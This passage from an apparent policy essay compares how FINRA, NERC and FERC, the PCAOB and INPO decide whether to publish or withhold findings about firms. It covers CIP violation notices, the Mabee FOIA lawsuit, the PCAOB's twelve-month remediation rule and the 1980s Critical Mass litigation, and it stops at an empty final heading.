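The strongest objection about fairness is about allegations that FINRA never proves. The Financial Services Institute, a trade association for brokerage firms and advisers, asked FINRA in 2013 not to post complaints that it had dismissed or withdrawn. Posting them would draw attention to accusations that had failed on the merits and could still damage a firm's reputation.

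FINRA replied that readers would see the outcome next to the complaint, that BrokerCheck already showed dismissed and withdrawn complaints, and that the SEC also leaves its original charges on the public record. The SEC accepted these arguments. But showing the outcome next to the complaint helps only people who look up the case. Someone who read about the accusation when FINRA filed it may never learn how it ended.

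The second point no longer fits the text of the rules, at least for withdrawn complaints. Rule 8312 now bars FINRA from showing a proceeding on BrokerCheck if the authority that started it has withdrawn or vacated it. The bar does not cover cases that end in dismissal. It also does not apply to FINRA's disciplinary database, where the 2013 policy was to post a withdrawn complaint together with the order withdrawing it. A broker whose case FINRA has withdrawn could have a clean BrokerCheck page while the complaint remained in the database.

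The institute raised a similar objection to keeping settled civil suits on BrokerCheck permanently. A regulator may sue several people at once, and the case can settle before a defendant who had nothing to do with the misconduct can be dismissed. That person would then have a permanent record. The SEC replied that BrokerCheck already showed these suits for ten years and that anyone could dispute inaccurate information.

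The dispute procedure does not solve the institute's problem. Under Rule 8312, FINRA will correct a record that misreports an event but will not consider disputes over the underlying allegations. If another regulator or a firm reported the information, FINRA defers to it on accuracy. FINRA's decision is final. If BrokerCheck accurately describes a suit against an innocent person, that person can therefore do little under this procedure except add a comment.

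Brokers who want to remove an accurately reported complaint can seek expungement, the deletion of the record from the registration system. They usually ask arbitrators to recommend it and then ask a court to confirm the award. FINRA normally leaves disputed information on BrokerCheck and adds a note that the broker contests it, but if the broker presents a court order to expunge the information, FINRA hides it while it evaluates the matter.

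Expungement addresses the objection that a false accusation can follow a broker for an entire career. But if arbitrators recommend it too readily, a customer may find a clean page for a broker with a long history of complaints, which is worse than finding no page if the customer relies on it. How often this happens depends on what brokers do after their records are expunged.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

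FINRA began a broad review of its rules and practices in 2025 under the name FINRA Forward, and commissioned Eckert and Paredes's report that July. FINRA's meetings with firms before it brings charges and its 90-day updates are part of the same effort. These reforms mainly help firms respond to accusations that are still private, which could reduce the number of weak complaints FINRA publishes.

Eckert and Paredes published 24 recommendations in June 2026, and several would change the public record. They want FINRA to make its database easier to search and, ideally, supply its cases to the legal research services that lawyers already use. The database goes back only to early 2005, and FINRA provides older decisions on request.

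They also want settlement letters to explain mitigating facts as well as aggravating ones, and to let firms publish their own statements of mitigation. When FINRA charges a firm with a violation, it often also alleges that the firm breached FINRA's rule on "commercial honor," even if the violation is technical. Eckert and Paredes warned that this can make customers and foreign regulators think the conduct was unethical. Critics who make this objection accept that FINRA should name firms, but want it to describe the firms' conduct more accurately.

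Eckert and Paredes also recommend that FINRA apply minor rule violation letters to more rules and raise the $2,500 limit. They do not present it this way, but the change would shrink the public record, because Rule 8313 does not cover these letters. Some cases that now end in a published settlement would end in an unpublished letter. The NRC's 2026 proposal to leave minor problems out of its inspection reports raised the same difficulty. An agency may have good reasons to deal with small faults quickly, but outsiders then lose a way to see whether those faults are becoming more common.

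As a partial remedy, Eckert and Paredes recommend that FINRA publish information about matters it resolves without formal enforcement, perhaps the number and type of cases in Rapid Remediation and similar programs. Investors would not learn which firms were involved, but they could see how much FINRA handles privately. If FINRA included minor rule violation letters in these counts, outsiders could also see whether it was using them to replace published settlements.

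When the report came out, Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, promised a public enforcement manual and said FINRA would need time to consider the other recommendations. Brian Rubin, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, said in The Daily Upside's *New FINRA Report Aims at Making Enforcement a Little Less Painful* that he expected FINRA to adopt nearly all of the report's recommendations to some degree.

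FINRA is separately reconsidering how it publishes arbitration awards, which settle disputes between customers and firms or within the industry. It took comments on an overhaul of its arbitration system from March 2 to May 1, 2026. Bracewell's *FINRA Facts And Trends* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that FINRA asked whether it should be able to redact some awards in its public database or remove them, and whether to make the database easier to search. Removing awards would weaken the argument that customers can check a broker before investing, since an award can show that an earlier customer lost money and proved it.

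The same request covers defamation claims that brokers bring over the forms firms file when a broker leaves. Some commenters want arbitrators to award damages only if they find the firm's statement false and made in bad faith and with malice. This would protect firms that report a departing broker's misconduct bluntly. Firms face these claims even though BrokerCheck does not show their stated reason for the departure, so keeping a statement from the public does not by itself protect the firm that wrote it.

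## Which violation notices NERC publishes and which it withholds

NERC normally publishes its penalties with the utility's name, as FINRA does. The exception is violations of the CIP standards, which cover cybersecurity. NERC published those notices without names for ten years, and since September 2020 it has withheld them entirely. FINRA redacts its cases mainly to protect customers, but NERC withholds the CIP notices because someone might use them to plan an attack on the grid.

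### From a violation to a notice

A case begins when a utility reports its own violation or when auditors find one. The Joint Trade Associations (2019), eight groups representing utilities, generators and large power users, told FERC that a clear majority of notices come from self-reports. NERC leaves most investigations to regional bodies, each covering one part of the continent. The regional body confirms the violation, judges how much risk it created, and sets a penalty or negotiates a settlement. If NERC approves the result, it files a notice of penalty with FERC. The penalty takes effect about a month later unless FERC reviews it or the utility appeals. For example, NERC filed nine notices on July 6, 2010, and on August 5 FERC closed at least two of them by announcing that it would not review them further.

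Under a FERC regulation, 18 CFR 39.7(b)(4), a violation stays nonpublic until NERC files the notice, or until the utility admits the violation or settles. This mostly spares utilities the problem that brokerage firms complained about at FINRA, where a published accusation can later fail. A utility can still appeal after the filing, and the ISO-RTO Council, which represents the operators of regional grids, wanted NERC to withhold the utility's name until every appeal had run out.

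The regulation also requires each notice to name the penalized entity. But (b)(4) keeps the outcome of a case nonpublic if the case relates to a cybersecurity incident or if disclosure would jeopardize grid security, unless FERC directs otherwise. Both sides of the later dispute could therefore cite the regulation in their favor.

Many violations are too minor for a full notice. NERC groups less serious ones in a spreadsheet notice, with a short entry for each. Under a process called find, fix, track, the regional body records a low-risk violation and its repair but imposes no penalty. A compliance exception is lighter still, because the regional body notes the problem without opening a formal enforcement case. According to the ISO-RTO Council, utilities report many of these problems out of caution, and some are arguably not violations. FERC accepted find, fix, track in March 2012 on conditions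 that included making some information public.

Whether NERC names a utility depends heavily on the type of standard it violated. NERC requires utilities to keep vegetation away from major transmission lines, since contact with trees helped cause the 2003 blackout. That is an ordinary reliability standard, and a notice about tree violations alone names the utility. Michael Mabee, who studies grid security and is suing FERC for the names of CIP violators, lists four exceptions in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025). In those cases, NERC combined tree violations with CIP violations in one notice and withheld the utility's name for both. Knowing about a utility's past tree violations would hardly help a hacker. NERC could have filed them separately and kept only the CIP violations anonymous.

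### Notices without names

NERC stopped naming CIP violators in July 2010, which Mabee attributes to industry pressure. FERC had already warned in its 2006 rules for grid oversight that even naming a company with a vulnerable system could let attackers concentrate on it.

Two of the notices from July 6, 2010 (dockets NP10-136 and NP10-138) show what the public could still read. Both utilities had violated CIP-004-1, which requires training and risk assessments, a form of background check, for people with access to critical computer systems. The first utility had since trained the affected staff and now required written, signed confirmation that someone had passed the assessment, instead of a spoken or emailed assurance. The second had trouble removing access for employees who had left or changed jobs. It began checking its badge system against personnel records twice a day instead of once,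 and it trained managers to revoke access promptly.

Another utility could learn a lot from these notices and might well check its own badge lists, but customers could not tell whether a notice was about their own utility.

FERC says that from 2018 onward it received an unprecedented number of FOIA requests for the nonpublic parts of CIP notices. Mabee, who describes himself in *Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025) as a private citizen and retired Army command sergeant major who has researched grid security for over a decade, sent several of them. One request, from January 2019, sought 1,384 identities missing from 190 dockets. Mabee (2019) argued that a name without the technical details would not help an adversary, since NERC had certified that the utilities had fixed the problems. He also argued that fear of bad publicity would make other utilities more careful.

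In September 2019 FERC gave Mabee the name in NP10-138, but in January 2021 it refused him the name in NP10-136. NERC had filed both notices on the same day, under the same standard, and had reported both problems fixed. By January 2025 FERC had released 141 names to him and withheld 1,349.

FERC's earlier letter, *FOIA FY20-43 Appeal Response*, called each release a "highly fact-dependent, case-by-case inquiry" and cited factors that may not be public. Two utilities with similar lapses can differ in how much damage an attack on them would do. But an outsider cannot tell a careful judgment about this from an arbitrary one, so the mixed results were bound to bring more requests and appeals.

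### The 2019 proposal

In *Statement of Commissioner LaFleur* (2019), Cheryl LaFleur, then a FERC commissioner, described the confidentiality of NERC's violation notices as a growing controversy. She was commenting on *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019), a proposal that FERC and NERC staff released on August 27.

A 2019 joint white paper from FERC and NERC proposed splitting each notice into a public cover letter, with the utility's name, the standards violated and the penalty, and a nonpublic attachment. NERC would file the notice only after the utility had fixed the problem, and could ask to keep the name secret if the case involved an actual cybersecurity incident. The change would not apply to older notices, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019).

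The staffs conceded that naming a violator might bring more scanning of its systems and more phishing emails. But they also saw a security benefit in moving all the detail into a closed attachment, which would end the risk that came with redacting notices line by line. That method gave NERC many chances to miss something, and a patient reader might deduce a weakness from details that each looked insignificant.

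The redacted notices described the mistake and the repair without identifying who was responsible. The proposed format would have identified who was responsible but left out what had happened.

Some utilities objected because they would lose a source of information that helped them improve their own security. Staff at some of the trade groups' member companies read every notice, and the groups asked NERC to find a secure way to share the same information. The ISO-RTO Council suggested a password-protected database of anonymized notices. It also pointed out that NERC's rules require comparable penalties for comparable violations, and that utilities used the notices to see what others had paid.

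Both groups also wanted the cover letter to omit the standard that was violated. The trade groups said that if a letter listed only CIP-005-5, which covers electronic security perimeters, an attacker would know to try that company's firewalls. The council said that a hacker who could see that a company repeatedly violated CIP-010, which covers changes to computer systems, would learn that the company has trouble noticing unauthorized changes. The trade groups added that attackers who read a notice of a completed repair might realize their method was no longer secret and develop another.

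The council also warned that naming companies would discourage self-reports, especially of borderline violations, because companies would fear attack. A manager might also stay quiet to avoid embarrassment, and it would be hard to tell the two motives apart. The council conceded that reputational damage alone should not justify withholding a company's name.

Neither group asked for complete secrecy. The trade groups said the new format might satisfy FERC's interest in transparency if the staffs modified it. The council proposed its own version of the cover letter, which would name the company and give the penalty and the number of violations and standards involved. It argued that this would let states and shareholders compare how well companies were handling security.

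### The reversal in September 2020

The staffs received 77 sets of comments. On September 23, 2020, they released a second white paper that abandoned both the proposal and NERC's practice of posting redacted notices. NERC now asks FERC to treat each CIP filing in its entirety as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), and FERC staff grant the designation. Congress exempted this category of sensitive grid information from FOIA in the 2015 FAST Act.

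The change went further than either industry group had requested in 2019. Morgan Lewis' *FERC and NERC Staff Change Course on Disclosure of CIP Violators* (2020) attributes the reversal to "significant pushback from the regulated community." Daniel Skees, a partner at the same law firm, said the new approach also followed recommendations from the Department of Energy, according to S&P Global's *Citing security risks, FERC, NERC to keep cyber violation details under wraps* (2020).

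The staffs' main reason was that publishing a company's name can direct attackers to it. A hacker looking for the weakest utility might target the named violators, even if they had fixed the specific problem. The trade groups reported that members whose names had been made public had noticed more attempted attacks, but they called this anecdotal and gave no figures.

Another reason was that harmless pieces of information can become dangerous when combined. FERC used this argument in its 2020 letter to Mabee, who had asked for the names of the utilities in six recent dockets. FERC answered that the redacted notices were already public and gave the standard, the specific requirement and considerable detail about the violation, so adding the name would reveal which company had the weakness.

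This argument is a reason not to publish the name and the details together, but it doesn't justify withholding both, since the 2019 proposal already kept the details secret. To oppose publishing only the name, the staffs had to claim that a name alone draws attacks. Publishing only the details is riskier than it seems, because names can come out later. In 2019 the press reported that Duke Energy and Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) were among the utilities fined for CIP violations. Once a name is out, readers can tell which company a redacted notice describes, and NERC cannot take back the details it posted.

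The staffs also argued that the law relies on penalties to secure compliance. Mary O'Driscoll, a FERC spokesperson, told Utility Dive that the relevant section of the Federal Power Act depends primarily on the prospect of substantial penalties, "not public scrutiny." That may be what Congress intended, but the same section covers the tree-trimming standard, and NERC names violators of that standard. If publicity adds little to the penalty, that is true in tree-trimming cases too, so this argument cannot justify treating CIP cases differently unless the justification rests mainly on the risk of attack.

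### The critics' replies

Tyson Slocum, who directs the energy program at the consumer group Public Citizen, called the reversal "a complete 180." He said no spike in attacks on Duke or PG&E had been reported after the press named them. He argued that customers are entitled to know how well a utility is doing because they pay for almost all of its cybersecurity spending through their rates. He suspected that utilities were mainly afraid of how violations would look to shareholders.

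Slocum's evidence about attacks is better than the trade groups' anecdote in one respect, because anyone can check which companies the press named. It is still weak, since a failed attempt to break into a utility would rarely make the news, and two companies over about a year are a small sample. The utilities could settle the question, because they keep records of attempted intrusions and know when their names came out. The trade groups could have compared the number of attempts before and after the names came out.

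Thomas Popik of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, a group that had long criticized the secrecy, told S&P Global that foreign adversaries already know the grid's weaknesses and that only the American public would be "left in the dark." He also thought the policy would undermine its own purpose, because state commissions decide whether utilities may charge customers for security improvements and will not approve significant funding without knowing which utilities have violated the standards. A utility could presumably show its violations to a state commission in confidence, so the problem may be less severe than he suggests, but customers who oppose a rate increase would still lack that evidence.

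Other critics had thought the 2019 proposal was too open. The lawyers Hutchins, Tiao and Eames noted that the staffs had admitted that naming companies could increase attacks. They argued that Congress had already chosen security over disclosure in the FAST Act, and questioned whether FERC should still be weighing the two.

Skees welcomed the 2020 policy on security grounds but regretted the end of the redacted notices. He said they had given the industry a "positive feedback loop" because utilities could see what problems others were having and how they fixed them. Withholding the notices can also weaken security, because a utility that would have found its own faulty badge list by reading about another's may leave the fault in place.

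### One violation in three formats

The notice in NP10-136, about missing training and unsigned background checks, illustrates the three policies. The first column shows what NERC published in 2010, and the others show how the same violation would look under the later formats.

| Part of the notice | Redacted notice, 2010 to 2020 | 2019 proposal | Since September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's name | Hidden | Public | Hidden |
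| Standard violated (CIP-004) | Public | Public | Hidden |
| Specific requirement within it | Public | Hidden | Hidden |
| The lapse and the repair | Public, after redaction | Hidden | Hidden |
| Penalty | Public | Public | Hidden |

FERC sees everything in all three cases. Under the redacted format, other utilities learned that it is risky to accept a spoken assurance that someone has passed a background check. Under the 2019 proposal, the utility's customers and shareholders would have learned that it had violated a rule on staff access and how much it paid in penalties. An attacker would have learned the same, and might have guessed that the utility was careless about who could enter its control rooms.

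Under the current rule, residents cannot learn from NERC whether their local utility has ever broken a cybersecurity rule, and other utilities cannot learn from it which mistakes are common.

The 2019 format seems better for a case like this one than for a case about firewalls. The standard on staff training and access covers several quite different failures, so an attacker learns fairly little from its number, while CIP-005-5 identifies a particular defense. The council's version, with the number of violations but not the standard, would have removed most of that difference. The public would have lost little, since few customers know what CIP-005-5 is.

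### Mabee's lawsuit

Mabee sued FERC in federal court in Washington in November 2019. In a statement on michaelmabee.info (2019), he noted that Russia and China had reportedly been probing the grid for over a decade, and said that if hiding violators' names made the country safer, "it would have worked by now." His argument proves little, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if the names had been public.

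The case concerns notices filed from July 2010 to July 2019, which the public could already read in redacted form. Mabee (2022) described two questions for the court, one for each FOIA exemption that FERC had used. Unlike Exemption 4, which protects INPO's reports, these exemptions do not depend on whether the information is commercial.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. FERC says the FAST Act protects the names as CEII, and FERC (2024) repeated that argument when it asked the court for judgment. Exemption 7(F) covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. FERC's 2020 letter cites a court decision that an agency using 7(F) does not have to weigh that danger against the benefits of release. If the court agrees that releasing the names would be dangerous, Mabee's arguments about accountability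 will not help him under that exemption.

Mabee makes several arguments against treating the names as CEII:

- FERC wrote in a 2016 order that merely giving a facility's name or general location is not CEII, and in 2018 it rejected the industry's request to reconsider.
- NERC publishes a registry of all 1,744 companies subject to its standards, with the functions each performs, which he thinks would be more useful to a terrorist than a list of past violators.
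- Every violation in the case was fixed more than five years before his declaration of January 2025, and most were fixed more than ten years before it.
- FERC has released some names and withheld others, which he says it could not do if the statute left it no discretion.

The first argument is weaker than it looks because the 2016 order concerned the names of facilities, whereas FERC objects to linking a company's name to a published description of its security lapse. The registry is similarly limited because it doesn't identify which companies had poor security.

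His argument about inconsistency is a good criticism of FERC, but it may not win the case. A statute can also qualify under Exemption 3 if it refers to particular types of matters to be withheld, and the FAST Act protects a defined type of information. FERC could have been wrong about some names even if the statute qualifies.

Mabee's best point is the age of the violations. He argues that naming the utilities endangers nobody if they fixed the problems, and that if they did not, FERC and NERC have misled the public. The trade groups answer that attackers look for companies with a history of weak defenses, whatever has happened since. That is plausible for a utility that violated several standards last year, but much less so for one whose staff missed their training before July 2010 and which has probably replaced many of its people and systems since.

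Because sensitivity can fade, FERC's rules limit a CEII designation to five years unless FERC renews it. But when a designation lapses, FERC still treats the document as nonpublic until an official decides to remove the protection, after giving the company a chance to comment, so even old notices are not released automatically. Releasing names automatically after, say, ten years would have met most of Mabee's requests without revealing much to an attacker about present defenses.

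Both sides' requests for judgment were pending before the court in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's July 2026 list, *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA*, does not include the FAST Act's provision on grid information. This suggests that no court had yet endorsed FERC's main legal argument, more than ten years after Congress passed the law. The list does not show how the case stands, because the department omits both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes that no court has considered.

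FERC does publish some lessons from cybersecurity reviews without naming anyone. In October 2025 its staff released a report on risks found in nonpublic audits of compliance with the CIP standards, according to Troutman Energy Report. Like FINRA's yearly summary of its examinations, the report lets companies learn from patterns across the industry. Utilities could once read about individual violations, but now they get the findings that auditors choose to publish.

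## Publishing audit inspection findings only if they go unfixed

INPO keeps a plant's evaluation private whether or not the utility acts on it, and FINRA publishes a decision even if the firm has since reformed. A middle approach is to publish a finding only if the problem isn't fixed by a deadline. In 2002 Congress chose this approach for one kind of finding about the accounting firms that audit public companies, which until then had relied on peer review.

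### Peer review before Enron

From the late 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants ran a program in which firms with public-company clients reviewed one another every three years. The reviewing firm examined the other's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks that should keep every audit sound. It then gave an unmodified, modified or adverse opinion on the whole system, and the opinion went into a public file. Investors therefore got an overall verdict on the firm, but from a competitor that would soon be reviewed itself.

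The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Around the turn of the year, Deloitte & Touche completed a peer review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it an unmodified opinion. After the telecommunications company WorldCom also failed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 and gave the job of reviewing auditors to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

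The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, but it is not a peer group. The SEC appoints its five board members, only two of whom may be certified public accountants, and the PCAOB's own staff inspect the firms. Auditors of public companies must register with the Board, which can discipline a firm for refusing to cooperate. The Board therefore depends less than INPO on what firms volunteer, and its promise of secrecy mainly gives them a reason to fix problems.

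### How the twelve-month rule works

The Board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Part I of each report is public. It describes audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, other breaches of auditing rules, and possible breaches of the rules on independence from clients. It does not name the audited companies, a choice the Board made early on, according to PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. Part II contains any criticisms of the firm's quality control and is private at first.

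Section 104(g)(2) of the Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, bars the Board from publishing these criticisms if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months of the report's date. An example prepared by PCAOB staff in 2026 shows how the steps fit together for a firm with yearly inspections:

1. From April to August 2025, inspectors examine the firm's audits of 2024 accounts.
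2. The firm gets a draft report and has 30 days to respond. The Board issues the final report, dated March 31, 2026, and aims to publish Part I by the end of June.
3. The firm has until March 31, 2027 to show that it has addressed each criticism in Part II.
4. Staff assess the evidence and make a recommendation, and the Board decides. Staff propose a target of four to nine months for this step, so the decision would come between the end of July and the end of December 2027.
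5. If the Board rejects a repair, the firm can ask the SEC for a private review. If the firm does not ask, or the SEC does not object, the Board adds the unfixed criticism to the public report.

If a firm fixes a fault in time, the PCAOB keeps it confidential permanently, which FINRA does not do. In 2006 the Board called this arrangement an "incentive-based framework," according to its *Board Issues Releases on Process for Firms to Address Quality Control Criticisms*.

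Firms facing punishment get more protection. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* explains that the Act makes the Board keep its investigations and disciplinary proceedings private until a case settles or becomes final. FINRA, by contrast, posts its complaint at the start. The Board has objected to the rule, and James Doty, its chairman from 2011 to 2018, asked Congress to open the proceedings. He argued that secrecy gives an accused firm a reason to prolong its case, since it can keep signing audits while investors know nothing of the charges. Members of Congress introduced bills to change the rule, but it still stood in 2025.

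### Deloitte's 2007 inspection

Deloitte was the first large firm to have criticisms of its quality control published. Inspectors worked at 18 of its US offices between March and November 2007. The Board issued its report in 2008 without the quality control part, and Deloitte's year to fix the problems ended in 2009. In October 2011 the Board reissued the report with nine new pages, according to the magazine CFO.

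In those pages, the inspectors traced faults in individual audits to habits across the firm. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms* quotes their complaint that "in too many instances" the support for significant parts of an audit "consisted of management's views," meaning that the auditors had taken the client's word for it. Areas of concern included estimates, income taxes and the work of outside specialists. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reported that the Board thought part of the cause might be "a Firm culture that allows, or tolerates" such methods.

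The Board's regular 2010 report on Deloitte had already made public problems with 15 audits, including some in which the firm had done too little to test management's assertions, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*. The explanation for these problems, which would have helped investors judge the audits that inspectors had not examined, stayed private until 2011.

Even when the PCAOB publishes a criticism, readers cannot tell from the release whether the weakness remains. The Board explained in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* that a release reflects only a firm's progress during the 12 months it had to fix the problem and implies nothing about later repairs. A firm can provide its own account. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits*, when the Board published criticisms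 that Ernst & Young had not addressed by July 2, 2011, it attached a statement from the firm and said it was not endorsing that statement.

### Evidence on lost clients and repairs

The threat of publication should work best if firms lose business when their findings become public. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, tested whether they do with a difference-in-difference model, which compares the change at affected firms with the change at others. After controlling for the previous year's change in market share, they found no evidence that clients reacted to the release of Part II.

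At earlier dates, firms criticized for their audit work lost market share after Part I came out, and firms criticized for their management lost it after the repair deadline but before the public release. Buslepp and colleagues concluded that clients already knew what Part II contained. Clients may have learned it from the auditors, since nothing in the Act or the Board's rules stops a firm from discussing its private criticisms with a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. If so, a firm can lose business over a finding that investors cannot read, much as a utility can pay a higher premium over a confidential INPO rating.

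Mullinnix, Cao and colleagues found stronger effects at KPMG, whose criticisms from 2014 and 2015 the Board released on January 25, 2019. KPMG faced a greater risk of losing clients, and those that stayed paid more for their audits, probably because KPMG was spending money to fix the problems. But its audits from the period criticized were not significantly worse than those of the other three large firms. The results are hard to interpret because a scandal over stolen inspection plans was damaging KPMG's reputation at the same time.

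Small firms can respond to published criticism by leaving the market. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) covers 158 reports released from 2004 to 2012 and links the number of published criticisms to small firms' decisions to give up their registration. Leaving may protect investors from a bad auditor, but it doesn't fix the problems inspectors found.

There is less evidence on whether firms fix the faults. The Board found that the four largest firms had adequately addressed the criticisms it sent them in August 2004, so it never published those. The PCAOB staff's 2026 *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* examined outcomes at 34 firms and found that first-time criticisms were far more likely than repeated ones to end in a satisfactory decision. The threat of publication may explain this, but it could also be that firms fix easy faults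 anyway and hard ones recur. The staff gave no success rates, and outsiders cannot read the criticisms that firms addressed, so they cannot test which explanation is right.

### Who judges the repair, and when

According to PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, a favorable decision means that the firm has shown "substantial, good-faith progress." The Board does not require proof that the fault is gone. Staff ask whether the firm has made a real change that addresses the criticism, designed it well, put it into practice, and shown that it works or can be expected to work.

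The 34 cases include examples of failed repairs. One firm offered training on final quality reviews, but only two of its seven responsible partners attended. Another simply asserted that all its staff exercised due care. The Board's staff also found that a strong repair can outweigh bad results in later inspections, but good later results cannot make up for a weak repair. This is sensible because a year is often too short for audits to show improvement, but it means the Board can keep a criticism private forever even though the fault persists. Any repair deadline for findings on AI models would have the same problem.

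The public also learns late when a firm fails to fix its problems. Staff say the Board has taken from four months to three years after the deadline to decide whether a firm has fixed them. On February 3, 2025, it published quality control criticisms from its 2021 inspection of Deloitte. Auditors must report their financial holdings so that their firm can check that they are independent of its clients. Deloitte's own checks for 2020 had found that 20 percent of the partners and principals sampled, and 33 percent of the managing directors and managers sampled, had unreported financial relationships.

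The Board had criticized the same weakness after its 2018, 2019 and 2020 inspections. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* gives the partners' figures from those reports as 26, 34 and 25 percent, so the rate improved somewhat but stayed high. Deloitte said it had begun a multiyear effort that included technology to spot conflicts as they arise.

Repeated releases had not fixed the problem, perhaps partly because they came so late. The public did not read the 2021 criticisms until the 2022, 2023 and 2024 inspections were over. A partner deciding in 2022 how much to spend on fixes could expect any embarrassment to come years later, perhaps under different leadership.

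Inspection information has also leaked. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the PCAOB gave KPMG confidential information about which audits the Board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reworked some of the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leak undermined the Board's quality control criticisms, because inspectors cannot judge a firm's normal work from files it has improved for them, but it did not expose those criticisms. The criminal trial revealed the names of several KPMG clients whose audits the Board had inspected, names that the Board's reports would have kept secret.

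### The Board in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a version of that year's tax and spending bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the Board's members. The Board's 2026 budget fell 9.4 percent to $362.1 million, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). Demetrios Logothetis, who became chairman in February 2026, has said the Board's first priority is changing the inspection program.

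The next inspection reports were much more favorable to the largest firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), by a skeptical commentator, reports that the share of their inspected audits with insufficient evidence was 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37 to 5 percent in two years. The commentator estimates the odds that the drop across the four firms from 2024 to 2025 would happen by chance at 1 in 14,000, and suspects that the Board or the SEC removed findings after firms privately challenged them.

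He concedes that this is speculation. The odds are evidence against luck, but not against real improvement or a change in which audits the inspectors chose. The Act keeps a firm's response to its draft report private, so the Board could not easily rebut his suspicion even if it were wrong. In October 2026 the Board published a staff update on the 2025 inspections, as the commentator had asked.

In September 2026 the Board also amended QC 1000, its new standard for firms' quality control systems. It had delayed the standard and then proposed changes because some provisions seemed unclear, costly or too prescriptive. On November 19 it approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 and proposed a permanent inspection program for the auditors of broker-dealers.

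PCAOB staff have suggested bigger changes to the inspection reports in discussion papers posted in August (PCAOB, 2026), but the Board has not adopted them. A severity scale would separate audit failures from lesser faults, and the least serious findings would be left out of the reports. Criticisms that a firm had failed to address would move to the front. Staff are also considering whether the law would let the Board publish more when a firm does not adequately fix a problem. The Board can speed up its own decisions, but only Congress can shorten the 12-month period set by statute.

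## Whether confidentiality makes people more candid

Unlike the PCAOB, INPO depends heavily on what people choose to tell it, and its officials say they would hear less if the results were public. That claim combines two predictions, and either could be true without the other.

If findings were public, a plant's staff might say less, and reviewers might write more gently. If only the reviewers' wording changes, they can still give the plant a blunt report and publish a milder one. But if a mechanic doesn't tell them that he set a valve by guesswork, neither report will mention it.

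Researchers could test the prediction about staff by interviewing workers at plants where they expect publication and at plants where they don't, and counting how many already known faults they mention. Even a survey asking workers who they think reads the reports would help. Testing the prediction about reviewers would require reports by the same organization on similar faults, some written for private readers and some for the public. A lawsuit over INPO's reports nearly produced the evidence about staff.

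### The 1984 request

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear arm of Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen, asked the NRC under FOIA for INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants, which were separate from its plant evaluations. After a significant incident, INPO's analysts wrote about its possible causes and effects, and sometimes made recommendations for every plant. They also wrote shorter notices about minor maintenance problems. Most of the facts came from the roughly 2,500 event reports that utilities filed publicly with the NRC each year, but the analysts also interviewed workers and encouraged them to speculate about mistakes, including their own.

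INPO sent these reports to all 55 member utilities, 26 foreign organizations and suppliers, the insurer NEIL, makers of the equipment concerned, and the NRC, all of which had to agree not to pass them on. INPO gives an evaluation only to the utility that runs the plant, as it later explained in a letter to the NRC. The lawsuit was therefore about documents that INPO guarded less closely than its evaluations. An argument that the reports circulated too widely for secrecy to matter would not apply to the evaluations.

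The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4, and Critical Mass sued. Courts in Washington then allowed an agency to withhold commercial information if releasing it was likely to impair the government's ability to get necessary information in the future. The court therefore had to consider evidence on whether disclosure would make INPO less candid. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for the NRC in 1986, reasoning that INPO's reports would be more candid and accurate if INPO provided them voluntarily than if the NRC had to demand them.

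A D.C. Circuit panel set his ruling aside in *Critical Mass Energy Project, Appellant v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court. INPO's chief executive, Zack Pate, had warned that INPO would give the NRC no more confidential documents if it released these reports. But INPO had not suggested that it would stop writing the reports or sending them to its members, and the NRC conceded that it could obtain them by subpoena or by requiring them as a condition of a plant's license. Pate's warning was therefore not enough, and the NRC also had to show that the reports would get worse.

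Ginsburg separated the facts that INPO collected from its analysis of them. The NRC argued in its brief that INPO would analyze events less candidly in public, but she found that its evidence concerned whether utilities would volunteer facts. The NRC was also inconsistent on that point, having admitted that the reports gave it no new underlying data while one of its own officials declared that they sometimes did. Ginsburg thought the worry about analysis "not implausible" but held that FOIA required more than plausibility, and she sent the case back for evidence.

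Judge James Buckley dissented in part. He thought the court should have asked whether the NRC could keep getting such information voluntarily, since Congress had written the exemption partly to encourage cooperation by people who had no obligation to the government. He added that asking what an agency could compel would require judges to rule on powers it had not used. His objection is strong on whether firms will share documents with the government, but it does not address whether a mechanic will talk to INPO.

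### The testimony the judges asked for

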